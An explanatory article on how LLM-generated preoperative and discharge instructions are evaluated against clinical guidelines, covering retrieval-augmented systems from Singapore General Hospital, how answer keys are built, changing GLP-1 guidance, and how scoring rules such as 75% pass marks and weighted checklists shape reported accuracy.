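# Evaluating LLM-generated patient instructions against clinical guidelines with expert panels: methods, accuracy figures and pitfalls

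## What is being tested: medical instructions written by models that look up guidelines

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text to write answers to prompts. Hospitals and researchers have begun to give these models a patient's case and ask for the instructions a clinician would otherwise write, such as when to stop eating before an operation, which tablets to pause, and what to watch for after going home. To check the instructions, researchers compare them with clinical guidelines (written recommendations for care) and have a panel of clinicians grade them. Many of the systems they test use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means that they search a store of guidelines for relevant passages and give these to the model along with the question.

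A team at Singapore General Hospital built two such systems for its clinic that assesses patients before surgery. *Development and Testing of Retrieval Augmented Generation in Large Language Models* (Ke, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes the first. *Retrieval Augmented Generation for 10 Large Language Models* (Ke, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes the second, which covered more models and added a set of international guidelines. GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, produced the best results in both studies. Both papers include the prompt and a complete case, so an outsider can follow the work from guideline to score.

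### What the instructions contain, and what follows from a mistake

Preoperative instructions cover much more than fasting. The first Singapore study graded six items: fasting times, whether to have a carbohydrate drink beforehand, medicines, tasks for the healthcare team, conditions that needed better control, and whether to postpone the operation. One case is a 38-year-old woman due for nose and sinus surgery. She has asthma, severe sleep apnoea (her breathing repeatedly stops during sleep) and diabetes, with an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over about three months) of 9.4%. The correct answers were that she should stop eating six hours before the operation and stop drinking water two hours before, have no carbohydrate drink, and bring her inhaler. Staff should give her a morning slot, test her blood sugar on the day, make sure she brings her breathing machine and book a high-dependency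 bed. They should also refer her to the hospital's internal medicine team and delay the operation until her diabetes improves.

Discharge instructions cover wound care, activity, new or stopped medicines, follow-up appointments, and the symptoms that mean the patient should return. Medication instructions (drug, dose, timing, route, duration) are part of the instructions for both the start and end of a stay, and also stand alone on a prescription. Yang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented generation for generative artificial intelligence in health care*, note that pharmacy technicians sometimes record the wrong dose, frequency or route when they copy a prescription into a standard format, and that models also generate incorrect drug information.

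The most visible result of poor preoperative preparation is a cancelled operation. *Incidence and root causes of surgery cancellations at an academic medical center* (Naderi-Boldaji, Banifatemi and colleagues, 2023) examined 29,978 elective cases at an Iranian teaching hospital. The hospital cancelled 6.3% of them on the day, about a tenth of those because the patient had not followed instructions. A national evaluation, *The Postponement and Cancellations in Elective Care study*, found a smaller share, 72 of 2,165 cancellations within 24 hours of surgery (3.3%). Neither figure separates wrong instructions from correct ones that patients ignored or misunderstood. At the Iranian hospital, 37% of cancellations occurred because the patient was unsuitable for the procedure, and earlier advice to treat a condition or postpone might have prevented some of these.

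Bodily harm is rarer. Patients fast because stomach contents can enter the lungs under anaesthesia, which is called aspiration. *Impact of liberal preoperative clear fluid fasting regimens* covered 306,900 anaesthetics in children at 31 centres. Some centres stopped clear fluids two hours before surgery, some stopped them one hour before, and some let children sip until they were called to theatre. Under every rule, there were between one and two confirmed cases of aspiration per 10,000 anaesthetics, and no child died of it. Fasting too long is also a mistake, and apparently a common one. *Feasibility and Safety of Liberal Fluid Fasting in an Orthogeriatric Department* cites measured fasts of 11 hours for liquids and 19 hours for solids.

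Patients who stop blood thinners too late before surgery may bleed, and those who stop too early may form a clot. *Assessment of Knowledge and Attitude of Anaesthetists in Utilizing Telehealth-Based Pre-anaesthesia Evaluation* lists a high INR, which means that blood is slow to clot, and failure to fast as reasons why operations could not go ahead. Diabetes drugs have their own timing rules. Patients who take an SGLT2 inhibitor too close to surgery risk ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that can develop while blood sugar looks nearly normal.

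A test with a few dozen written cases cannot measure how often such rare events occur, so researchers grade the text against the guideline instead.

### Guidelines, and why hospitals write their own versions

The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) defines clinical practice guidelines as recommendations informed by a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives, which excludes consensus statements and expert advice. Published recommendations often have weaker support. The book cites a count of practice bulletins from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists in which good and consistent scientific evidence supported only 29% of the recommendations.

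The 35 documents in the Singapore store include the executive summary of the American cardiology guideline on heart assessment before non-cardiac surgery, twelve recovery protocols for particular operations, such as knee replacement or caesarean section, and a document about nurses who obtain consent for anaesthesia. Guideline concordance, the degree to which an answer matches a named guideline, can therefore mean agreement with reviewed evidence or with the routine of one hospital.

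Hospitals have sound reasons to keep their own routines, because patients, staffing, equipment and budgets differ and a national recommendation may be impractical on a given ward. Pieper, Pachanov and colleagues (2025), in *Locally adapted guidelines*, describe the usual remedy, which is to modify a guideline made in one setting for use in another. In a Dutch example initiated by an insurance company, the local version of a diabetes guideline tightened the blood pressure target from below 150/85 to below 140/85. It is uncertain whether local adaptation helps patients, as Pieper and colleagues found only five randomised trials of locally adapted guidelines, all conducted more than 20 years ago. The Singapore hospital's rules on who may see a nurse instead of a doctor are stricter than those in other countries, which Ke and colleagues attribute to a health system led heavily by doctors.

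An LLM trained on text from around the world may therefore give advice that is right in Boston but wrong in Singapore. This is the best argument for having it look up local guidelines.

### How the first Singapore system finds its passages

Ke and colleagues first converted the guidelines, including diagrams, from PDF to plain text with PyPDF2, a free software package. Such software can extract the words in a flow chart but lose the arrows. Suppose a chart sends patients with an HbA1c above some limit to a specialist and everyone else to surgery. After conversion, the text may contain the limit, "refer" and "proceed" as three unconnected lines. The researchers acknowledge that decision trees and diagrams may convert poorly and add noise. No later step can recover the lost connections from the text, although the model may guess them from its training data.

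The software then cuts the text into chunks of 1,000 units, each overlapping the next by 100, so that a sentence at a boundary is more likely to appear whole in one chunk. It is a little unclear what a unit is. Ke and colleagues tie it to OpenAI's cl100k tokenizer, which would make it a token, or about three-quarters of an English word on average. Ten full chunks would then come to 10,000 tokens, but the paper gives GPT-4's limit as 8,000. Either many chunks were shorter than the maximum, or some text never reached the model, or the units were characters and a chunk was about one long paragraph. The difference matters because short chunks are more likely to separate a rule from its exception, with "stop this drug" in one chunk and "unless the patient has a recent stent" in the next.

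An embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, converts each chunk into a vector, a list of 1,536 numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It converts the query in the same way. The system then compares the query vector q with each chunk vector c by cosine similarity:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖) = Σ qᵢcᵢ / (√Σ qᵢ² × √Σ cᵢ²), for i from 1 to 1,536

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths, on the bottom, makes the score depend only on direction. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. With two numbers per vector instead of 1,536, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96.

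This kind of closeness reflects a passage's topic better than whether the passage applies to the patient. A sentence telling patients to stop a drug and one telling them to continue it share most of their words and may get almost the same score. Retrieval is harder still when several guidelines apply to one patient. The woman with sinus trouble falls under the guidelines on fasting, diabetes, sleep apnoea, respiratory disease and obesity, and if her whole note is used as the query, a single vector has to represent all five topics.

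Pinecone, the online database that stores the vectors, returns the 10 nearest chunks. Passages ranked lower never reach the model, even if they are relevant, but retrieving more chunks would let in more irrelevant text. The team chose the chunk size and the number of chunks by testing combinations on a separate dataset, where the best combination had an average retrieval score of 0.84. They left an objective assessment of the retrieved text for later work.

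Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts judge the passages that a typical system retrieved for 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none was. The share of factual responses from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, fell from 68.0% without retrieval to 62.0% with it. When the search missed the evidence for an essential point, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B included that point 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% without retrieval, which suggests that poor passages led it to leave out things it would otherwise have mentioned.

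These percentages should not be applied to the Singapore study. Kim and colleagues searched a broad medical collection, while a search of 35 documents on one subject has fewer ways to go wrong. In the Singapore study, GPT-4 scored higher with retrieval than without. When Kim and colleagues rewrote the queries and filtered out irrelevant passages, all nine models they tested did better than with the typical retrieval system, but the two strongest did no better than without retrieval.

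In the last step, generation, the model writes its answer from the case and the chunks. For the woman with sinus trouble, GPT-4 advised holding her "diabetes medications" on the morning of surgery, though her only listed medicine is an inhaler. It also told staff to follow an enhanced-recovery protocol for patients with sleep apnoea. The store contains a sleep apnoea guideline and a dozen enhanced-recovery protocols, but none that combines the two. The prompt may have encouraged instructions like these, since it stated that the model's instructions were final and forbade uncertain answers.

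The second Singapore system arranges its text in a tree, with small chunks under larger parent passages. When a search finds enough chunks under one parent, the system gives the model more of that parent passage. It can pass on up to 30 chunks, so the model receives longer continuous stretches of a guideline.

A third system from the same hospital, a chatbot for clinic staff called PEACH, does not use retrieval. Ke, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)*, condensed more than 400 pages of local protocols into 35,634 words and put all of them into the prompt of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This avoids search failures, though condensing the protocols can also lose detail. One error recurred every time the question was repeated: PEACH said to stop empagliflozin, an SGLT2 inhibitor, one day before surgery instead of three. The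 protocol read "SGLT2 inhibitors (eg. dapagliflozin): To stop for 3 days" and did not name empagliflozin. After the team added the name, all three repeats were correct. A guideline written for anaesthetists can leave out such details, and a model may need them stated. Gaps in coverage are a larger problem. The protocols contained the answer to 27 of the 54 staff questions for which the researchers recorded coverage.

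### The parts of an evaluation

Evaluations of these systems follow roughly the same order. Researchers first write or collect scenarios, each describing a single patient case. The Singapore team drew 14 at random from de-identified clinic notes, each with a different condition. Researchers then prepare an answer key, which the Singapore team based on the guidelines and had an expert panel review. Next, they run the model under fixed settings. In the first study, the team set GPT-4's temperature, which controls how random its word choice is, to zero.

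Clinicians grade the output against the key. In Singapore, an item passed if at least 75% of it was right and it contained no serious medical error. Doctors answer the same scenarios for comparison. In the first study, four junior doctors took an average of ten minutes a case, while the model took 15 to 20 seconds. The second study added four senior anaesthetists from Singapore, Taiwan and the United States to assess fitness for surgery. The first study then used a chi-square test to check whether chance could explain a gap between two groups, and Cohen's h to measure the size of the gap between two percentages.

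The first study's main result, 91.4% for GPT-4 with retrieval against 86.3% for the doctors, depends on all of these choices. A different panel or a stricter pass mark would change both numbers even if the model stayed the same.

### Instructions for patients and instructions for colleagues

In the Singapore prompt, the model played an anaesthetist writing instructions "targeted to your fellow medical colleagues". Much of the answer key makes sense only to such readers. For example, "Book Post-op HD" is a request for a high-dependency bed, which a patient can't act on. The two studies therefore tested whether GPT-4 reaches the right clinical decisions in a form doctors can use, but did not test wording meant for patients.

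The distinction is easy to lose because the same tools soon serve both kinds of reader. Ke and colleagues suggest that their approach could help draft patient instructions, and PEACH already drafts them, according to Singapore General Hospital's *SGH-grown PEACH keeps patients safe* (2025). Other groups build for patients from the start. For example, Ho, Guan and colleagues (2025) describe a retrieval-based chatbot for patient education in *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Neurosurgery*.

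Wording that is harmless between colleagues can mislead a patient. The answer key for the sinus case says "no clear water up to 2 hours before the operation". An anaesthetist knows the rule and understands that the patient may drink water until two hours before surgery. The patient could just as easily conclude that water is forbidden until then and allowed in the last two hours, when she must not drink.

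## Turning guidelines into an answer key

A guideline covers a class of patients. Before anyone can grade an answer, someone has to work out what the guideline means for the one person in a scenario, who has several conditions, a list of medicines and a date for surgery. The result is the answer key, the set of answers that count as correct. An accuracy figure measures agreement with this key, so the judgment of the people who write it strongly affects the score.

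### From clinic note to correct answer

For the second Singapore study, Ke and colleagues had two practising perioperative anaesthesiologists (specialists in care before, during and after surgery) review the guideline-based answers for the 14 clinic cases. They discussed any disagreements until they settled on a single answer.

Having two reviewers agree on the answer key is quick and cheap, but the finished key doesn't show how hard each answer was to reach. An entry both reviewers thought obvious counts as much as one they argued over. With only two people, the more senior or more stubborn one may also prevail without being right. By contrast, *Elective peri‐operative management of adults taking glucagon‐like peptide‐1 receptor agonists*, a British consensus statement on drugs for diabetes and weight loss, used a three-round Delphi method, in which panel members vote on each statement,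 see how the group voted, and vote again. The panel included surgeons, physicians, pharmacists and people with lived experience as well as anaesthetists. A pharmacist would be a useful addition to any panel that writes a key on medicines.

The exact wording of a key also determines what counts as a mistake. In the example that Ke and colleagues print, the fasting entry is no food for "at least 6 hours" before the operation, which sets a minimum but no maximum. In their first study, the junior doctors scored 56 out of 56 for fasting. In the second paper, they note that most of the doctors' fasting instructions had patients take nothing at all after midnight. For an operation at 2 p.m., that means 14 hours without water. If the doctors in the first study wrote the same kind of instruction, the graders gave full marks to advice that keeps patients thirsty for no benefit. If the entry had also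 set a maximum, the graders would have marked that advice as wrong.

### What happens to the hard cases

ACE inhibitors are common blood pressure tablets. Patients who take one on the morning of surgery may have a sharp drop in blood pressure under anaesthesia, while those who skip it may have high blood pressure afterwards. Ke and colleagues thought there was too little evidence to choose between the two, so they accepted both "stop" and "continue" as correct.

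Accepting either answer is fair because the question is open, but it also means that any system that takes a position is marked correct. Suppose three of the 14 patients took an ACE inhibitor, and a stricter panel had decided that all three should stop it. A system that always advised patients to continue might then fail the medicines item for those three and score 11 out of 14 (79%), instead of 14 out of 14 under the lenient key.

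The hospital still has to decide whether a patient stops or continues the tablet. If the model tells her to stop and the anaesthetist tells her to continue, both instructions are correct under this key, but she doesn't know which to follow. The most useful answer might be that practice differs and she should ask her anaesthetist, but the Singapore prompt forbade uncertain answers.

The researchers handled doubtful cases differently on their main question, whether the patient was fit for surgery or should wait, and used only scenarios with a clear directive. This was reasonable, because there is no correct answer to grade against if competent anaesthetists would be evenly divided. But borderline patients are probably the ones a clinic would most like help with. Ke and colleagues mention cancer treatment as an area where the choice to postpone is much less clear.

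Leaving borderline patients out of a test could raise the score substantially. A clinic might have 70% clear cases and 30% borderline ones, and a model might agree with a good panel on 95% of the clear cases and 60% of the borderline ones. Its accuracy across the whole clinic would then be 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 60, or 84.5%. Tested only on the clear cases, it would score 95%.

An accuracy figure also has to be read against the mix of correct answers. With the international guidelines, GPT-4 was right about fitness for surgery in 54 of 56 answers (96.4%), from four runs on each of 14 cases. Ke and colleagues also report a false negative rate of 25%. Because GPT-4 made only two errors, false negatives were possible in at most eight answers, or two cases. One verdict, presumably "postpone", was therefore correct for at most two patients. A program that always gave the other verdict, without using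 the notes, would have scored at least 85.7% (12 of 14), while the doctors scored 86.6%. If the cases had been split evenly between the two verdicts, the program would have scored 50%.

### When the store and the key share a source

*Artificial intelligence-driven clinical guideline recommendations in maternal care* (Pérez, Giraldo-Forero and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on Colombia's national guideline for pregnancy and birth. One physician wrote ten questions and took the correct answers from the guideline. The researchers split the same guideline into 1,920 chunks for the models to search and told the models to answer from the retrieved text. The same physician marked each answer right or wrong, using the guideline's literal answer, the context and clinical judgment. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, did best, with nine of the ten answers marked right.

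This test is circular. One question was about the ideal week of pregnancy to start check-ups, and a model could answer it correctly by repeating the relevant sentence from the guideline. If the guideline had the week wrong, a model would probably have been marked right for repeating the error and wrong for correcting it. The physician's own judgment was the only safeguard against this. The score of nine out of ten shows that the system was usually faithful to the document, but it is very little evidence that the document is right or suits a particular woman.

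For advice to suit a patient, the guideline has to be right for most people in her position, she has to resemble those people, and the model has to reproduce the guideline. A circular test measures only how well the model reproduces the guideline. If the guideline suits 90% of the patients it covers and the model reproduces it 95% of the time, the test score would be 95%, but only about 86% of patients (0.90 × 0.95) would get suitable advice, leaving aside errors that happen to help.

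The Singapore key has some of the same problem. It sends the woman with sinus trouble to the hospital's own internal medicine team, so it evidently draws on local protocols like those in the store. In the second study, the team also ran the models with 23 international guidelines and with no guidelines, which allows a partial check. If the shared source explained the results, GPT-4 should have done best with the local documents. On fitness for surgery, it scored 92.9% with the local guidelines, 92.9% with none and 96.4% with the international set. One case out of 14 is worth seven percentage points, so these results are practically the same, and circularity doesn't seem to have inflated the fitness score. The check is weak, though, because the hospital had adapted its protocols from international ones and the American cardiology guideline was in both sets.

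A hospital may reply that it wants the model to adhere to its protocol. The Singapore prompt included the instruction to "follow strictly the department's guidelines", as a junior doctor there would be expected to do. The people who wrote the protocol have already adapted it to local conditions, and the hospital would not want a program to revisit their decisions for each patient. Uniform instructions also let the surgical team know what each patient has been told.

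This is a good reply, and it justifies the test as a check on whether the system follows the protocol, but not as proof that the advice is safe, since that also depends on the protocol. Grading against the protocol also makes the comparison with doctors harder to interpret. Of the four senior anaesthetists who judged fitness for surgery, two worked in Taiwan and one in the United States, and Ke and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals set different thresholds for fitness. A doctor who applied the threshold from home could be marked wrong in Singapore for a decision that colleagues at home would support. The restriction to clear cases should have reduced this problem, but differences between hospitals may still explain some of the gap between GPT-4 and the doctors.

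Evaluators can learn more by grading the same answers against two keys. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's recommendations for 30 patients with both guidelines and the decisions of a tumour board, a meeting where specialists agree on each patient's treatment. If a board decides against standard chemotherapy because a patient is frail, a model that recommends it will match the guideline but not the board's decision, and a guideline key alone would count that recommendation as a success.

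### Guidelines that change or disagree

GLP-1 receptor agonists, such as semaglutide, treat diabetes and obesity. About one in eight American adults takes one, according to *GLP-1 Era Arrives in the OR* (Newman, 2026). The drugs slow stomach emptying, so a patient who has fasted correctly may still have food in the stomach when the anaesthetic starts.

In June 2023, a task force of the American Society of Anesthesiologists published its first advice on these drugs, *American Society of Anesthesiologists Consensus-Based Guidance on Preoperative Management* (Joshi, Abdelmalak and colleagues, 2023). The task force suggested that patients consider skipping a daily drug on the day of surgery and stopping a weekly one a week before. It called the evidence, several case reports, sparse. It did not change the fasting times because it had no evidence for different ones.

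In October 2024, the same society and four others, including the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA), announced that most patients could keep taking the drugs as prescribed, according to the AGA's *Most patients can continue GLP-1 anti-obesity drugs before surgery*. The full text is *Safe Use of Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists in the Perioperative Period* (Kindel, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which Girish Joshi, the first author of the 2023 advice, co-wrote. A later review, *Non-insulin diabetes medicines*, describes the change as a reversal of the society's original position. Like the 2023 advice, the new text was not a formal guideline. The five societies stressed that they meant it only as guidance, according to the medical news site MDedge.

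In June 2025, a group led by the Society for Perioperative Assessment and Quality Improvement issued further advice. OR Manager's *New GLP-1 guidance urges longer fasting before anesthesia* (2025) reports that patients need not stop taking GLP-1 drugs but should fast for longer. Becker's ASC's *Anesthesia and GLP-1s* specifies 24 hours without solid food.

For a woman who injects semaglutide once a week and has no stomach symptoms or other risk factors, a panel writing its answer key in July 2023 would probably have said to skip a dose and fast for the usual time. A panel following the new guidance in November 2024 would have said to take the dose, and one following the June 2025 advice would have said to take it and eat nothing solid for a whole day. The same model answer could therefore be right one year and wrong the next. If the hospital never replaced the 2023 document in either the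 document store or the answer key, the system would still get full marks for superseded advice.

The advice may well change again. In an October 2026 interview, TopMedTalk's *GLP-1 Receptor Agonists and Anaesthesia*, the anaesthetist Karim El-Boghdadly described a study of about 47,000 cases at some 130 British hospitals. Stomach contents came back up, or entered the lungs, in about 1 in 70 of the patients on GLP-1 drugs and about 1 in 800 of the others. That is an elevenfold difference, but only about 1,300 patients were on the drugs, and roughly 19 of them were affected. The comparison is also unadjusted, so other differences between the groups, such as weight or diabetes, may explain some of the gap. It isn't obvious that returning to the 2023 rule would help. Çitilcioğlu and Kaya Özdoğan (2026), in *Perioperative Management of Patients using GLP-1 Receptor Agonists*, note that the effect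 on the stomach can persist despite standard fasting and a short break from the drug.

A right-or-wrong key also hides how tentative such advice is. Joshi and colleagues wrote "consider holding", but a key entry that reads "hold for one week" turns a suggestion based on case reports into a firm instruction. The same can happen in a model's answer. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* (Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues, 2026) examined answers based on four European colorectal guidelines and raised the concern that a model may present recommendations as definitive advice without conveying their strength or the quality of the evidence. If the key records only the action, graders will mark such an answer as correct.

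The American cardiology guideline in the Singapore store is now out of date. The first paper cites the 2014 edition, which the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology replaced in September 2024 with *Guideline for Perioperative Cardiovascular Management for Noncardiac Surgery* (Thompson, Fleischmann and colleagues, 2024). The Singapore team was not at fault, since the second paper cites web pages that the researchers visited in June 2024, three months before the change. But the published scores measure agreement with an answer key that predates the current guideline.

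The new guideline still leaves much about blood pressure tablets to judgment. Thompson and colleagues consider it reasonable for most patients to continue the tablets through surgery, a recommendation they grade as expert opinion. They advise caution for people aged 65 or over and for anyone likely to have low blood pressure during the operation.

Current guidelines can also contradict each other. Thompson and colleagues recommend stopping SGLT2 inhibitors three to four days before surgery (at least three for empagliflozin). The British consensus panel recommends omitting them only on the day before and the day of the procedure. The PEACH chatbot's advice to stop empagliflozin one day before surgery was therefore a mistake in Singapore, but a British panel could have marked it correct.

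Some researchers draw their questions from several guidelines. Polat, Dünki and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence-generated recommendations clinically safe*, took 33 questions from four bodies' recommendations on preventing blood clots after joint replacement, a subject on which the researchers say even experts persistently disagree. When guidelines are combined this way, the answer key has to specify which body's advice counts for each question, because an answer that follows one guideline may contradict another. The key should also give the edition and date of each guideline. Researchers who keep the model's answers can regrade them when a guideline changes without rerunning the model.

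### A test in which the model writes the guideline

In the studies so far, the model either had a finished guideline to search or relied on its training. In *Concordance Between Clinical Practice Recommendations Generated by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers instead gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 the research behind a guideline and had it write the recommendations. The guideline was Vía RICA 2026, the Spanish protocol for enhanced recovery after surgery, which has 103 expert recommendations grouped into 17 bundles. The model searched the expert panel's collection of 617 articles, which the researchers had split into 36,054 chunks.

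This design removes part of the circularity, because the model could not look up the recommendations in the store. It still had an advantage, because the panel had already chosen which articles mattered.

The hard part was defining a match, since two people rarely word a recommendation the same way. The researchers used two methods. The first compared recommendations by cosine similarity, the measure that retrieval systems use to find passages. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best set of pairs, then matched each of the model's recommendations with at most one of the experts' to maximize total similarity. In the second method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 499 borderline pairs on their clinical meaning. Its agreement with two clinicians, corrected for chance, was 0.57 and 0.88, and the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.64. Those figures are reassuring, but a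 different model would have been a better judge, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was grading its own recommendations.

The researchers summarised the results with precision, the share of the model's recommendations that matched an expert one, and F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of the experts' recommendations that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision was between 0.70 and 0.81, so most of what the model wrote agreed with the experts. F1, pooled across all the bundles, was between 0.61 and 0.69. If the lower precision goes with the lower F1 and the higher with the higher, recall was about 0.54 to 0.60. The model would then have found roughly 55 to 62 of the 103 recommendations and missed more than 40.

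Some of those gaps may come from how the researchers counted. The model wrote between three and eight recommendations per bundle, however many the experts had written. Suppose the experts list ten short recommendations and the model covers the same content in five longer ones, each combining two of theirs. Under one-to-one matching, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67, which is within the range the researchers found, even though the model omitted nothing. A model that wrote only five of the ten short recommendations would get the same score.

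In the study, cosine similarity also could not tell recommendations apart within a narrow clinical field. This is a serious weakness because a grading method has to distinguish "stop" from "continue".

*Lessons Learned From AI-Assisted Guideline Generation in Parastomal Hernia Repair* (Śmietański, Zamkowski and Tyszka, 2026) describes a similar test that used a GPT model, 52 clinical papers and nine questions about hernias that form beside a stoma (a surgical opening in the abdomen for waste). The test compared the model's recommendations with a 2017 European guideline. That guideline had been public for years, so the model may have been trained on it and memorized some of the answers. A guideline published after the model's training ended would be a cleaner test, provided its recommendations differ from those in earlier editions.

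## Scoring an answer: correct, incomplete or hallucinated

Once a panel has agreed on the answer key, graders need a rule for scoring instructions against it. A model's answer rarely matches the key exactly. It may leave out one part of four, add advice about a drug the patient doesn't take, or express the right idea vaguely. The same answer can earn very different marks under different scoring rules.

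### Four common rules

Scenario 1 in Ke and colleagues' paper is a woman awaiting sinus surgery. The key's instructions to the healthcare team have four parts: give her a morning slot, test her blood sugar on the day, have her bring her breathing machine, and book a high-dependency bed. An answer that leaves out only the breathing machine is far worse than one that leaves out only the morning slot, because a patient with severe sleep apnoea may keep stopping breathing after an anaesthetic.

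The simplest rule is to mark each answer right or wrong. In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, a baseline model got 102 of 120 answers right and a version with retrieval got 110. Such figures are easy to understand and compare, but they don't show whether the retrieval version's ten errors were dangerous or trivial. When an answer has several parts, graders also have to decide how many it needs to count as right. If they require all of them, both answers about the sinus patient are marked wrong.

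Graders can instead score an answer by the share of required parts it includes. Both answers then score 75%. This method gives credit for partial work, but it gives a breathing machine and a morning slot equal weight.

On an agreement scale, the grader reads a statement such as "the response is accurate" and picks a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A clinician can take importance into account, perhaps giving a 2 for the missing breathing machine and a 4 for the missing slot. But one clinician's 4 may be another's 3. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, reduces this problem by describing in words what each score requires. However, its scale for conversational quality gives a 4 to conversations too short to judge, so an average can include good marks that don't reflect performance.

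The fourth rule is a weighted checklist. HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of test conversations about health, has a separate list of criteria for each conversation. Physicians wrote the criteria and gave each one a value between −10 and +10. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the calculation, which for one conversation is:

score = Σ wⱼzⱼ / Σ max(wⱼ, 0)

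Here wⱼ is the value of criterion j, and zⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The denominator is the highest possible score. Criteria with negative values describe bad behaviour, so an answer that meets one loses points and can score below zero. The overall score is the average across conversations.

Suppose a panel gave the breathing machine 10 points, the high-dependency bed 8, the blood sugar test 5 and the morning slot 2. The answer without the breathing machine would score 15/25 (60%), and the answer without the morning slot would score 23/25 (92%).

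| Scoring rule | Breathing machine missing | Morning slot missing |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, all parts required | Wrong | Wrong |
| Share of parts present | 75% | 75% |
| Right if at least 75% present | Right | Right |
| Checklist with the weights above | 60% | 92% |

Only the checklist distinguishes the two answers, because someone decided beforehand what mattered most. Scores also depend on how the panel divides up the criteria. HealthBench uses a language model to grade other models' answers. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reproduces the grader's instructions, which say that a criterion with several parts is met only if the answer meets all of them, though it needn't include every listed example. Under that rule, if the panel wrote the four instructions as one criterion, both answers would score zero.

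### The 75% rule

The Singapore team applied its pass mark of 75% to the share of parts present, so an answer with three of the four parts passes even if it leaves out the breathing machine. In their second paper, Ke and colleagues use the same example, saying that this omission could be critical for a high-risk patient, while leaving out a preference for morning surgery might matter little. They chose 75% because the importance of an omission varies and the field had no established threshold. That variation is a good reason to give the parts different weights, but a single pass mark weights them all equally.

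The team's other rule, that a serious medical error fails an answer, may not catch dangerous omissions. In the second paper, the rule covers responses "containing critical medical errors", such as wrong fasting instructions or doses. An answer that never mentions the breathing machine contains nothing false, so it would still count as correct unless the graders chose to treat a dangerous omission as an error.

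The team repeated the analysis with pass marks of 65% and 85% to see whether the choice of 75% mattered. This check is weaker than it sounds, because answers with few required parts have only a few possible scores. An answer with one or two required parts must include all of them to pass at any of the three marks. With three parts, two right (67%) passes at 65% but not at 75%. With four, three right (75%) passes at 65% and 75% but not at 85%. In scenario 1, only the instructions to the healthcare team have more than two parts, so switching between these pass marks can't affect the other items.

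The published results of the check also look wrong. The supplement gives odds ratios (a measure of how far two success rates differ) comparing GPT-4 using international guidelines with the doctors and with 29 other model set-ups. Each of the 30 odds ratios is the same, to two decimal places, at the 85% pass mark as at 75%. That could happen only if almost no answers scored between the two marks, which is where a score of three parts out of four falls. The most likely explanation is a copying mistake, in which case there are no published results for the stricter pass mark.

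### Marking one published answer

The first paper prints GPT-4's full answer to scenario 1, written with retrieval from the hospital's guidelines. The table sets it beside the key.

| Item | Answer key | GPT-4's answer | Possible mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasting | No food for at least 6 hours; "no clear water up to 2 hours" before | No solids or milk after midnight; clear fluids until 2 hours before | Right, if midnight is acceptable |
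| Carbohydrate drink | No | No | Right |
| Medicines | Bring the inhaler | Bring the inhaler and use it as needed; hold diabetes medicines that morning and bring them too | Right, if the diabetes medicines don't count against it |
| Healthcare team | Morning slot; blood sugar test on the day; breathing machine; high-dependency bed | Breathing machine; high-dependency or intensive care bed on standby; "manage perioperative blood glucose levels" | Two or three parts of four |
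| Conditions to improve | Refer to the internal medicine perioperative team for diabetes | Improve blood sugar control and consider an endocrinologist if necessary; make sure asthma is under control | Right, if naming the problem is enough |
| Delay the operation | Yes, for diabetes | Yes, "consider delaying" for diabetes and asthma | Right |

Stopping solids at midnight meets the answer key's six-hour minimum for any operation at 6 a.m. or later, but the prompt asked for a number of hours before surgery, which this answer doesn't give. GPT-4's wording on water is clearer than the key's, and a grader who took the key literally would have to mark a correct answer wrong.

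The advice on medicines is harder to mark. The answer includes everything in the key, so it scores 100% on required content. It also includes the advice about diabetes medicines that aren't on her list. If she takes none, that advice has no effect. But the list may be incomplete, since she has poorly controlled diabetes and hasn't seen an outpatient doctor for over a year. If she were taking an SGLT2 inhibitor, holding it on the morning of surgery would be too late, because the hospital stops those drugs three days before. A better answer would have pointed out that no diabetes drug was listed and asked staff to check, but it would have earned no credit for this under the key.

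For the healthcare team, the answer doesn't mention a morning slot. It doesn't specify a blood sugar test on the day either, but it has a general line about managing glucose under a different heading. If a grader accepts that line, the item scores three parts of four, exactly 75%, and passes; otherwise it scores 50% and fails at every pass mark the team tried.

GPT-4 also named the right condition to improve, but it didn't say which team to refer her to, and it made the referral optional. The second paper praises a GPT-4 answer to this scenario for naming the hospital's internal medicine team, but neither of the two full answers the researchers printed names that team.

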